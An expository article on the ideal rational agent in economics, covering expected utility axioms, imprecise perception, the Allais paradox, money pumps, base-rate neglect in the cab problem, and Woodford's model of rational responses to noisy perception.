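# Bounded Rationality, Imperfect Perception and the Ideal Rational Agent in Economics

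## The ideal rational agent and the place of perception

In economics, the ideal rational agent is a hypothetical chooser with consistent preferences and beliefs who always takes the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. John Stuart Mill described a self-interested "economic man" in 1844, and later economists expressed the idea mathematically. Economists now use it both to predict what people will do and to judge whether people chose well.

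Real people perceive prices, quantities and odds only roughly, and their choices often differ from the ideal agent's. Some economists count these differences as errors. Others reply that people may be choosing as well as anyone could with such rough perception, and still others doubt that the ideal agent was ever the right standard. Much of this disagreement is about where perception enters the theory, and perception plays little part in the textbook version.

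### The axioms and the formula

The modern theory dates from 1944, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from a few conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has a compact version with three axioms. The agent compares prospects, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each.

The first axiom, ordering, requires that she can compare any two prospects and that if she likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, she likes P at least as much as R. Continuity requires that when she ranks three prospects from best to worst, there are some odds at which she is indifferent between the middle one and a gamble on the other two. No outcome can therefore be so good or so bad that no odds could make up for it. Independence, the axiom that later experiments challenged most, requires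 that if she prefers P to Q, she also prefers a coin toss between P and R to one between Q and R, whatever R is, because both tosses offer the same chance of R.

An agent who satisfies all three ranks prospects as if she had given each outcome $x_i$ a number $u(x_i)$, its utility, and compared prospects by

$$V(P)=\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i).$$

An ideal agent is offered a coin toss that costs her €10 on tails and pays €20 on heads. If she values every euro equally, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5, and she accepts. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the bet is worth €0 and she is indifferent. A second agent, offered the same two bets, owns €100 and has a utility equal to the square root of her wealth, so each extra euro matters a little less to her than the one before. Her utility is √100 = 10 if she doesn't bet. The fair coin gives her an expected utility of ½√90 + ½√120, about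 10.22, so she accepts it too. The second bet gives about 9.98, so she refuses it. Both agents are ideal because the axioms allow a person to dislike risk, and to want anything else, as long as her preferences are consistent.

The axioms also don't require the agent to see accurately. That requirement comes earlier, in the definition of a prospect, which assumes she knows the outcomes and probabilities before she ranks anything. Suppose a third person always treats a €20 prize as if it were €9 and ranks her bets consistently on that basis. She violates no axiom, but she still turns down the fair coin, which is worth €5 to her given her own preferences. An observer who saw only her choices could conclude that she has unusual tastes.

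### Predicting, advising and evaluating

Bell, Raiffa and Tversky, in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, separate three uses of a theory of choice and propose a different test for each. Researchers use a theory descriptively to predict or explain what people do, and should check it against observed choices. Used normatively, the theory describes how an idealised reasoner would choose, and can be criticised only as an idealisation. Advisers who use it prescriptively should judge it by whether real people, with the abilities they have, decide better with its help.

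One of their examples shows how much the three can differ. McNeil and colleagues asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of every 100 patients, the first treatment kills 10 during treatment and leaves 38 alive after five years, while the second kills none during treatment and leaves 26 alive after five years. When the researchers gave the figures as survival rates, 37% chose the second treatment; when they gave the same figures as death rates, 61% did. A descriptive theory has to account for that gap. On a normative theory, an ideal agent would make the same choice both times, because the two wordings carry the same information. The adviser is in the hardest position, because most people who were shown their own inconsistency wanted to resolve it but were unclear which of the two preferences to change.

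In the best-known defence of the ideal agent, Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player does not know the equations for the paths of the balls, but he makes his shots *as if* he did. A forecaster who assumes he knows them will predict his shots well, because a player who could not reach roughly the same result in some other way would not be an expert. Similarly, firms may behave as if they had calculated the most profitable price.

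This defence is reasonable within limits, and Friedman was clear about them. The formula for bodies falling in a vacuum works for a compact ball dropped from a roof but fails badly for a feather, which needs another formula. We attribute that failure to the formula. Likewise, if the ideal agent is only a forecasting device, a person's departure from the forecast shows that the device has limits, and we cannot yet conclude anything about her rationality. Calling her choice an error treats the ideal as a norm, which needs a separate argument.

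### Imperfect information and imprecise perception

The standard theory was built for uncertainty and does not assume that people know everything. In the subjective version, as Bell and colleagues explain, the theorist represents everything the agent is unsure of as "states of the world", and the agent gives each state a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that these probabilities can be read as either her degrees of belief or objective chances. Someone who buys a used car with a hidden fault in the gearbox may therefore have chosen perfectly, if she weighed the chance of a fault and paid a price that reflected it.

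Imprecise perception differs from missing information because it remains even when nothing is hidden. Woodford (2019), in *Modeling Imprecision in Perception, Valuation and Choice*, discusses an experiment that Mosteller and Nogee published in 1951. They repeatedly offered a subject a gamble that cost 5 cents and paid either a larger prize or nothing, with equal odds. He accepted more often as the prize rose, but for several mid-range prizes he accepted the gamble on some trials and refused the identical gamble on others. He had the same information each time, so missing information cannot explain his inconsistency.

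The standard theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows logically from what she already knows, which makes it hard to treat her doubt about how good a gamble is as ordinary uncertainty, with its own probabilities. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the subjective version of the theory, recognized that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He thought that a theory that allowed for the cost of thinking might end in paradox, though he could not prove it. Similarly, a price and a weight together determine the price per gram, so an ideal agent who has read the labels on two packs in a supermarket cannot be unsure which is cheaper per gram, though real shoppers often are.

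Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) argue in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* that people hold numbers in mind in more than one form. A person can repeat a figure exactly but still rely on an approximate sense of its size when comparing or combining amounts quickly. Their evidence includes a study in which Dehaene and Marques asked people to estimate the prices of products. The spread of the estimates grew in proportion to the price, as it does when people estimate the number of dots in a cloud, even though everyone had originally seen the prices as exact numerals. Economists call this kind of random imprecision cognitive noise.

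Khaw and colleagues do not expect anyone to choose 20 dollars over 22 by accident, and they accept that numerate adults who take enough care can calculate an average without this kind of random error. The rough sense of size matters when the numerals do not make the answer obvious and the person does not stop to calculate.

### Three standards for one choice

A shopper wants the coffee that costs less per gram. A 375 g pack costs €4.50 (€1.20 per 100 g), and a 560 g pack of the same coffee costs €7.00 (€1.25 per 100 g). She glances at both labels and takes the large pack. Did she make a mistake?

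The options have true features $x$, which she represents imprecisely as $r$, and option $a$ is worth $u(a,x)$ to her. If the features include probabilities, as in a lottery, $u(a,x)$ is an expected utility. By the full-information standard, the right choice maximises $u(a,x)$. That choice is the small pack, so she made an error that cost her 28 cents.

The right choice by the given-perception standard maximises $E[u(a,x)\mid r]$, the expected value of the option given only her representation. Applying the standard requires knowing how reliable her glance is. Suppose that in this shop the large pack is the cheaper one in 80 cases out of 100, that her glance identifies the cheaper pack 70% of the time, and that today it favoured the small one. Out of 100 such visits, the glance will wrongly favour the small pack in 24 (30% of 80) and rightly favour it in 14 (70% of 20). So when her glance favours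 the small pack, the large one is still cheaper 24 times in 38, or 63% of the time. She was therefore right to choose the large pack, even though the small one was in fact cheaper today. Trusting her glance would have been an error by the given-perception standard, although by luck it would have got her the cheaper coffee.

The given-capacity standard also covers how hard she looked. She now chooses a way of looking, $\pi$, which determines how $r$ depends on $x$, together with a rule for acting on what she sees, so as to maximise

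$$E[u(a(r),x)]-K(\pi),$$

where $K(\pi)$ is the cost of the attention and thought. Say that the wrong pack costs her 30 cents on average. After the glance there is a 37% chance that the large pack is the wrong one, so exact arithmetic would save her about 11 cents. If half a minute of long division is worth more to her than that, she was right to skip it. If she is buying fifty packs for a café, the expected saving is about €5.50, and skipping the sum is probably an error, even though the large pack is still the best choice given what she has seen.

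CHOICE, an Australian consumer group, showed 1,011 grocery buyers images of products and asked which was the best value for money. The share who picked the right product was 63% without unit prices and 76% with them. More than a third of the answers given without unit prices were therefore errors by the full-information standard. We cannot tell from these percentages how many were errors by the other two standards, which depend on what each person made of the labels and how much effort the question deserved.

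In *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, Caplin and Martin (2011) had 36 subjects choose repeatedly among three options, each worth the sum of twenty numbers on a screen. All the numbers were visible, and subjects had an incentive to find the largest sum, but they found it in only 54% of rounds. Caplin and Martin then tested whether subjects would have done better by consistently switching from one option to another, such as picking the second whenever they had picked the first. No such switch would have improved results in any version of the task. In one version, for example, the first option was the best in 54% of the rounds in which subjects chose it, and each of the others was the best in 23%. So 46% of the choices were errors by the full-information standard, but this test found none by the standard that takes subjects' perception as given.

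The test is lenient because it pools all the subjects, so a few poor choosers could go undetected, and because it can detect only wholesale switches from one option to another. It also does not show whether the subjects should have added more carefully. That question falls under the given-capacity standard. Caplin and Dean (2015) address it in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, where they ask how far apparent mistakes reflect irrationality and how far they reflect a rational trade-off between the cost of information and its benefits.

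One worry about moving away from the full-information standard is that, as Caplin and Martin warn, some distorted perception of reality can rationalise any behaviour. A shopper who always bought the more expensive pack would be faultless if we could suppose that she sees the higher price as the lower one. To prevent this, they assume that people know from experience how their perceptions relate to results. In the coffee example, the shopper must have learned that large packs are cheaper in 80 cases out of 100. If she brought the habit from a shop where this was true to one where it is not, it is much less clear how we should judge her.

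All three standards describe someone who maximises something. Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 to replace economic man with a chooser of realistic abilities, and critics in his tradition doubt that maximising is the right test. For everyone else, whether a departure from the ideal is an error depends on the standard used. The dispute is over which of the three, if any, should be used to judge whether a person has chosen badly, and whether the answer is the same for an economist explaining the choice as for a government that wants to correct it.

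## The view that departures from the ideal are errors

By the full-information standard, a shopper who takes the more expensive pack of coffee has made a mistake, even if it was sensible for her to only glance at the labels. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a stricter standard in their book *Nudge* (2008). They count a decision as bad if people would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (2020).

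Much of the evidence that people fall short of the ideal comes from the heuristics and biases programme, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the early 1970s. They proposed that people often judge by mental shortcuts, or heuristics. Someone estimating how common suicide is, for example, may go by how easily cases come to mind. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky say that these shortcuts are often useful but lead to characteristic errors.

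A person who is content with her choice may ask why she should care about an economist's ideal. Its defenders have answered that she would agree with them if she thought it over, that inconsistency can cost her money, and that some judgements are factually wrong.

### Savage changes his mind

Leonard Savage was in Paris in May 1952 to present his axioms for expected utility at a symposium. During a lunch break, the French economist Maurice Allais asked him to choose one gamble from each of two pairs. In the first pair, Gamble 1 paid $500,000 for certain, and Gamble 2 offered a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second pair, Gamble 3 offered an 11% chance of $500,000, and Gamble 4 offered a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

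Savage preferred Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, as many people do. If we set the utility of winning nothing at zero, his first preference implies

$$u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000)+0.89\,u(500{,}000),$$

which simplifies to $0.11\,u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000)$. His second preference implies the reverse. No set of utilities fits both, so Savage had broken his own theory.

He later pictured the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets (prizes in dollars):

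| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 0 |
| Gamble 4 | 0 | 2,500,000 | 0 |

Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he picks, so he ignored them. On the other 11 tickets, both pairs offer the same choice between a sure 500,000 dollars and a 10-to-1 chance of 2,500,000 dollars. He preferred the sure 500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, although he still felt drawn to his first answer.

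Savage wrote that he had corrected an error. He thought that preferences are subjective and in one sense cannot be wrong, but "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". His example, in The Big Questions' *the noble savage* (2010), is a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to order a radio with it because the extra cost seems trivial compared with the price of the car. He then realises that he would never spend that much on a radio if he already owned the car.

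Kahneman and Tversky took a similar view in their 1979 paper introducing prospect theory, their rival account of how people choose under risk. They wrote that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them, but often have no chance to discover that they have broken a rule they wish to obey. Thaler likewise says that he and Sunstein only want to reduce what people themselves would call errors.

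This argument is attractive because the person supplies the standard herself. But Savage could also have restored consistency by keeping Gamble 4 and moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, as someone keener on the 10-to-1 chance would have done. Dietrich and colleagues point out that an economist who wants to correct other people's choices has to know which choice was the mistake, and cannot tell this from the inconsistency alone.

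Savage also had to redraw the problem before he changed his mind, and the way a problem is described can change preferences in either direction. The best-known demonstration is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981. Subjects chose between two programmes to fight an outbreak that threatened to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read about the same programmes described by the number of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

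An ideal agent would make the same choice under both wordings, as with the lung cancer treatments. Critics have questioned whether the two wordings convey the same information, since "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. Even so, most people who switched with the wording would probably find it hard to defend the switch. It is less obvious that a choice made from Savage's table should count for more than one made from Allais's list of chances. Savage's defenders can argue that someone who has seen both descriptions knows more than someone who has seen one, so her second answer deserves more weight.

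### Showing people the axiom they broke

Savage had an unusual personal interest in the outcome, since the axioms were his. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave 110 people, mainly undergraduates, a similar chance to reconsider, with real money at stake.

Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked each subject which rules she wanted her choices to follow. Six of the rules were axioms, which they explained with coloured circles instead of algebra. A subject who selected transitivity, for example, agreed that if she chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters could choose A over C for her. If she didn't select it, she made that choice herself. About 85% of subjects selected each axiom. To check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw, the experimenters also included a reversed version of each axiom, such as a rule that would choose C over A in the example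 above. Only about 10% selected these.

Subjects then answered 33 lottery questions, many of which had produced violations in earlier experiments. Wanting to follow an axiom did not seem to help subjects follow it. Those who had selected an axiom broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the last stage, each subject saw the rule she had endorsed next to the choices that broke it. She might have picked a 20% chance of 10 dollars from a set of three lotteries, for example, but passed it over for a 40% chance of 6 dollars when the third lottery was missing. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The results for all six axioms, and for four of them separately, were as follows:

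| Axiom | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives (removing an option you did not pick should not change your choice) | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance (a better chance of a larger prize, at every prize level, is better) | 29% | 21% | 49% |

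So people who resolved a conflict usually did it in the axiom's favour, as Savage had. The conflicts they left alone are harder to interpret. Dominance was the most popular rule, selected by 90%, and it is hard to believe that half of the people who broke it objected on principle to better odds. Some may not have understood the conflict, and some may have been tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts, subjects left 33% of the first ones they saw unresolved and 65% of the last.

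Independence is the axiom at stake in Allais's problem, and the support for Savage is weak there. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether people changed their choices to fit a real axiom more often than to fit a reversed one. If they don't, the revisions may show only that some people like to follow whatever rule they are shown. The reanalysis found a clear difference for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives but for none of the other four axioms. A new experiment in the same paper, with 451 people, confirmed the difference for irrelevant alternatives, but at much lower rates. People corrected 21% of their violations of the real rule and 7% of their violations of the reversed one. In an earlier online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of cases, and the rate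 was the same for its reverse.

Bayle and colleagues report that Slovic and Tversky in 1974 and Humphrey and Kruse in 2024 also showed people Savage's argument for the independence axiom, and that violations persisted. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people reject the axiom, but also that they may not see what it requires. The violations are mistakes only if the second explanation is right.

Nielsen and Rehbeck have some evidence on this, though it is only correlational. Online subjects who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their lottery choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about as likely to drop it (30%) as to change their choices to fit it (27%). This is not what we would expect if careful thought led people to Savage's conclusion. But subjects who understood the instructions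 better were more likely to select independence in the first place.

The reflection argument therefore gives good support to transitivity but poor support to the axiom that Savage used it to defend. Savage's followers could still say that the axioms bind rational people whether or not real people accept them. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, rejects this reply because he thinks Savage's case for the axioms relied on assumptions that experiments have since refuted.

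### Money pumps

Inconsistent preferences can cost a person money, which may matter to her even if the inconsistency itself doesn't. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay €1 to swap any of them for one she likes better. She owns A. A trader offers her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She accepts each time and ends up with A again, €3 poorer. The trader can then repeat the cycle, which economists call a money pump.

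A more realistic version uses a pattern that Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971. They offered people a bet with a 35/36 chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1/36 chance of losing 1 dollar, and another with an 11/36 chance of winning 16 dollars and a 25/36 chance of losing 1.50. The two are worth almost the same on average, about 3.86 and 3.85 dollars. Many people preferred to play the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Say that someone prices them at 3 and 5 dollars. A trader sells her the long shot for 5, exchanges it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and then buys that back for 3. She has lost 2 dollars and owns nothing. (This assumes that she would pay as much for a bet as she would ask for it.)

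People with Allais-type preferences can also be money-pumped. In an example on the website Read the Sequences, a player first faces a draw that she has a 34% chance of surviving. If she survives, a switch determines her prize. Setting A gives her 24,000 dollars for certain, and setting B gives her a 33-in-34 chance of 27,000. Before the draw, then, A offers a 34% chance of 24,000 dollars and B a 33% chance of 27,000. She prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. If she survives the draw, she prefers the certain 24,000 and pays another penny to move the switch back. She could have had the same prize for free by leaving the switch at A. However, the pump works only on someone who decides afresh at each stage. A player who foresees her change of mind, or who sticks to her first plan, keeps at least one of her pennies.

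In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig looked for evidence that any of this happens. They found 107 articles on money pumps and related arguments, and none showed a real person repeatedly losing money through intransitive choices. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals like the one with the two bets, only four tested whether the reversals left people worse off. When they asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of harm from incoherence, they received ten suggestions and thought one worth a closer look. They add that this lack of evidence does not show that incoherence is harmless. Many researchers seem to have thought the harm too obvious to need checking, and others may have looked, found nothing and had trouble publishing the result.

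The evidence for intransitive preferences is doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that experimenters usually collect the choices at different moments, and a person who changes her mind between questions has not held inconsistent preferences at any one time. Random imprecision would also make preferences look intransitive. A subject who sometimes accepts and sometimes refuses the same gamble, like Mosteller and Nogee's, will occasionally produce a cycle by accident, but a trader could not rely on such cycles to make a profit.

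In the four studies that did make people pay, most people learned quickly. In one, the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of exploitation and fell below 5% after nine. In another, the number of reversals dropped from 55 to 1 after three transactions. Arkes and colleagues take this as a reason to worry less about incoherence. The results count against the idea that inconsistent people can be exploited indefinitely, but they also give some support to the view that reversals are mistakes, because people gave them up once they saw the consequences. The support is limited, since a person can learn not to trade with a cheat without changing her mind about which bet she likes.

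Consistency may also do little to improve people's decisions outside the laboratory. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all economists, for their beliefs about prostate cancer screening, then checked whether each person's estimates were consistent under the rules of probability and whether they matched the medical evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. The result illustrates that consistent beliefs can be badly wrong, though one study on one subject cannot settle much.

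### Judgements and the facts

Two lines of equal length can look unequal when arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. We call this an illusion because measuring the lines with a ruler shows that they are equal. Checking the viewer's judgements for consistency would not reveal the error, because she may see the same line as longer every time. Someone who always treats a €20 prize as if it were €9 is also consistent, so she could not be exploited with a money pump. Arguments from consistency therefore cannot establish the full-information standard on their own, and a comparison with something outside the person is needed.

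Kahneman and Tversky say that they often compared biases of judgement to errors of perception. In one of their examples, a mountain looks closer on a clear day than on a hazy one, although its distance has not changed. In one of their experiments, an arbitrary number shifted people's estimates of how many African countries belonged to the United Nations, a figure anyone could look up.

*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman 1981) discusses a version of their most famous problem about evidence, which has no such simple answer to look up. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that he identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time in similar light. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

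By Bayes's rule, the probability is the share of correct "Blue" reports among all the "Blue" reports he would make:

$$P(\text{Blue}\mid\text{says Blue})=\frac{0.15\times0.80}{0.15\times0.80+0.85\times0.20}=\frac{0.12}{0.29}=\frac{12}{29}\approx 0.41.$$

The cab was probably Green, even though the witness said it was Blue. *The Taxicab Problem* (Futility Closet, 2019) reports that most subjects put the chance of Blue above 50%, and *Base-Rate Fallacy* (Hofstra University) gives the typical answer as about 80%, the same as the witness's accuracy. These people neglected the base rate, which is how common each kind of cab is.

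The ideal agent in this problem does not see the cab and relies on a witness who saw it badly. Under the full-information standard, she would only have to name the cab's true colour. She reaches 12/29 by allowing for the witness's imperfect perception, just as the coffee shopper who knew that large packs were usually cheaper allowed for her own unreliable glance. So the answer of 80% is an error even by the given-perception standard, provided that people understood the question as the experimenters meant it.

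The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that people who answer 80% may not be wrong. If the 80% in the problem means the share of the witness's statements that are true, then 80% is the right answer and the mix of cabs in the city is irrelevant. The problem's wording makes this reading natural. Half the cabs in the court's test were Blue, so 80% of the cabs he called Blue really were Blue. On the street that share falls to 41%, because there are many more Green cabs to mistake for Blue ones. But the 41% figure is right only if he reports what he sees in the same way in both places. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum pointed out in 1983 that a witness who knows Blue cabs are rare might say "Blue" only when he is unusually sure. A juror who then discounted his report because Blue cabs are rare would be counting their rarity twice.

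Gerd Gigerenzer went further and argued in 1991 that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory at all. Some statisticians use "probability" only for how often something happens in the long run and refuse to apply it to a single event such as this accident. On their view, there is no correct probability for subjects to miss. Gigerenzer also argued that many of the errors disappear when the questions are about frequencies. The cab problem is easier in that form. Out of 100 cabs, 15 are Blue, and the witness calls 12 of them Blue. The other 85 are Green, and he calls 17 of them Blue. So 12 of the 29 cabs he calls Blue are Blue. In the simplest studies of such problems, about 4% of people find the answer when they get percentages and about 24% when they get counts, so most people still get it wrong.

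In their 1996 reply, Kahneman and Tversky said that the philosophical objection applied to only two of the twelve biases in their best-known article, since the other ten did not involve the probability of single events. They also pointed out that they had found in 1983 that frequencies largely removed one error, rating "A and B" as more likely than A alone. But frequencies did not remove base-rate neglect, which survived in experiments where people drew numbered balls from a bingo cage and could see that the sampling was random. Even in Gigerenzer's own study, the answers missed the Bayesian ones by 6.6% to 15.5%, always in the direction that Kahneman and Tversky would have predicted. They conceded that people generally give base rates too little weight but do not ignore them.

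Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, answered that Kahneman and Tversky had misdescribed his position, that their standards of good reasoning were too narrow, and that their heuristics were vague enough to explain anything. The charge of vagueness seems too strong for the heuristic behind base-rate neglect, judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype. Kahneman and Tversky had asked one group to rank occupations by how well they fit a description of a person, and another to rank them by probability. The two rankings were almost the same, even when people knew that the description was a poor guide. The complaint about narrow standards has more force for questions like the cab problem, where the right answer depends on how people interpreted the question.

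An experiment by Gluck and Bower, which Kahneman and Tversky cite, is harder to explain away. Subjects learned to diagnose two diseases from patients' symptoms, with immediate feedback over 250 cases. One disease was three times as common as the other. Afterwards the subjects estimated how often patients with each symptom had the rare disease, and they answered as though the two diseases were equally common. No one had given them a percentage to misread, and the question was about frequencies. Caplin and Martin assume that people learn such frequencies from experience, but these subjects did not, despite having plenty of it.

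## The view that people respond rationally to noisy perception

Like Kahneman and Tversky, the economist Michael Woodford compares biases of judgement to errors of perception, but he draws a more favourable conclusion about people's rationality, because many perceptual biases are what we would expect from someone making the best use of poor evidence. In *Inattentive Valuation and Reference-Dependent Choice*, Woodford (2015) proposed that people misjudge economic options for the same reason, and that their perceptions are as accurate on average as a nervous system with limited capacity can make them in the environment to which they have adapted. On this view, people can be wrong about the facts in predictable ways without having reasoned badly.

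### Why the best estimate is biased

In 1868 Karl von Vierordt listened to pairs of taps and tried to reproduce the time between them. He made the short intervals too long and the long ones too short. Woodford describes a similar experiment from 1909, in which Hollingworth asked a subject to reproduce distances by moving an arm. The distances ran from 10 to 70 mm in one session, from 30 to 150 mm in another and from 70 to 250 mm in a third. When reproducing 70 mm, the subject moved too short a distance if 70 mm was the longest in the session, too long a distance if it was the shortest, and about the right distance if it was in the middle. This pull towards the average of what a person usually encounters is called regression bias.

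Woodford (2025), in *Lecture 2*, explains it with a simple model. The true size $X$ of things varies from case to case around a mean $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$. The mind holds only a noisy impression $r$, which equals $X$ plus a random error with variance $\nu^2$. If both follow the normal bell curve, then

$$X\sim N(\mu,\sigma^2),\qquad r\mid X\sim N(X,\nu^2).$$

By Bayes's rule, the probability of each possible $X$, given the impression $r$, is proportional to how common that $X$ is multiplied by how likely it is to produce $r$:

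$$p(X\mid r)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(X-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{(r-X)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

This is another bell curve. Its peak is at the value of $X$ for which $(X-\mu)/\sigma^2=(r-X)/\nu^2$, and solving for $X$ gives

$$\hat X(r)=\mu+\beta(r-\mu),\qquad \beta=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}.$$

The peak of a bell curve is its mean, which is the estimate with the smallest average squared error. Since $\beta$ is less than 1, the best estimate lies between the impression and the usual value.

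Suppose a woman buys second-hand lamps and judges their value by eye. The lamps are worth €20 on average, and their values and her errors each have a standard deviation of €5. Because the two variances are equal, $\beta$ is ½, and her best estimate is halfway between €20 and her impression. Her impression of a lamp worth €30 is €30 on average, so her estimate of its value averages €25.

Squared error is the random spread of the estimates plus the square of their bias. If she reports her raw impression, the bias is zero and the spread is 25. If she reports the best estimate, the spread falls to $\beta^2\nu^2=6.25$, but she adds a bias that depends on the lamp:

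| True value of the lamp | Mean squared error of the impression | Mean squared error of the best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| €20 | 25 | 6.25 |
| €25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| €30 | 25 | 31.25 |
| Average over all lamps | 25 | 12.5 |

Her errors are half as large by this measure when she uses the biased estimate. For the €30 lamp she would have done better to trust her impression, but she can't tell when she is looking at a €30 lamp. An impression of €30 sometimes comes from a lamp worth that much and more often from a cheaper one that she has overrated. The lamps that give her this impression are worth €25 on average, which is the estimate she gives.

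If every lamp in the shop costs €27, she should buy only when her best estimate is above €27, which requires an impression above €34. A lamp worth €30 gives her an impression that high only 21% of the time, so she passes up a €3 bargain in about four cases out of five. Each of those refusals is an error by the full-information standard but not by the given-perception standard. If she bought whenever her impression was above €27, she would get 73% of the lamps worth €30, but she would also buy many that she had overrated. The lamps she bought would be worth about €25.40 on average, less than she paid.

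The model also predicts that the bias will grow as perception gets noisier. If her eyesight worsened and $\nu^2$ rose to 75, $\beta$ would fall to ¼ and she would judge the €30 lamp at €22.50 on average. Woodford cites several perceptual experiments that found this effect. When Xiang and colleagues gave people less time to estimate the number of items in a display, the estimates became both more variable and more biased towards the middle. Stocker and Simoncelli found a stronger bias in judgements of speed when the moving image had less contrast. These findings are good evidence for the model, since someone who just had a habit of playing safe would have no particular reason to do it more when the image was faint.

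However, the biased estimate is best only for a person who knows what is usual. If our buyer kept estimating the same way in a shop where lamps were worth €40 on average, her mean squared error would be 112.5, compared with 25 if she trusted her eyes. Woodford accepts that people have to learn what is usual in each setting and expects their estimates to shift as they learn. Gluck and Bower's experiment with the two diseases suggests that this learning can fail.

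People sometimes adjust well for base rates when they interpret noisy perceptions. In an experiment that Green and Swets reported, a listener had to say whether a burst of static contained a faint tone. The experimenters varied the share of trials with a tone from 10% to 90%. The more common the tone was, the more often the listener reported it, both when it was present and when it was absent, and the results stayed close to the best that anyone with the same hearing could have achieved. Most people fail to make this adjustment in the cab problem, so it may come more easily in perception than in conscious reasoning, although one listener is weak evidence.

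### Imprecise numbers

We perceive lamps, taps and tones through the senses, but most economic experiments present bets as written numbers. The claim that people also have only a rough sense of a written number's size therefore needs separate evidence.

Woodford (2025), in *Lecture 1*, describes a 1990 experiment in which Dehaene, Dupoux and Mehler showed people two-digit numerals and asked them to press one of two keys as quickly as possible to indicate whether the number was larger or smaller than 65. People were faster and more accurate the further the number was from 65. They seem to have compared the numbers as rough sizes, much as they would compare two lengths, rather than digit by digit. Someone comparing digit by digit could answer from the first digit alone unless it was a 6, and so would be just as fast for 59 as for 51. But people were slower for the high 50s than for the low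 50s, and their response times did not jump between the 50s and the 60s.

Khaw and colleagues also cite as evidence patients who could still make fairly accurate approximate judgements about numbers after brain injuries left them unable to do simple arithmetic. They point out, too, that the errors are not the kind that come from misreading or mishearing a number. Someone who misheard $34.13 would be more likely to think it was $44.13 than $34.89, but someone relying on a rough sense of size would more easily confuse it with $34.89.

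People usually perceive large quantities less precisely than small ones. According to Weber's law, which dates from research in the 1830s, the smallest difference that people can reliably detect grows in proportion to the quantities they are comparing. Woodford illustrates this with data from Krueger, who asked people which of two sheets of paper had more Xs typed on it. To pick the fuller sheet three times out of four, they needed a difference of about 3 Xs when the first sheet had 25, 12 when it had 100 and 32 when it had 400. These differences are 12%, 12% and 8% of the number on the first sheet, so the law is only approximately right here.

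A simple way to build Weber's law into the model is to assume that the mind stores the logarithm of a number with a constant amount of noise:

$$r\sim N(\log X,\nu^2).$$

Equal ratios are then equal distances, so 5 and 10 are as far apart as 50 and 100. The chance of judging correctly that $X_2$ is larger than $X_1$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\log(X_2/X_1)}{\sqrt2\,\nu}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, as Weber's law requires.

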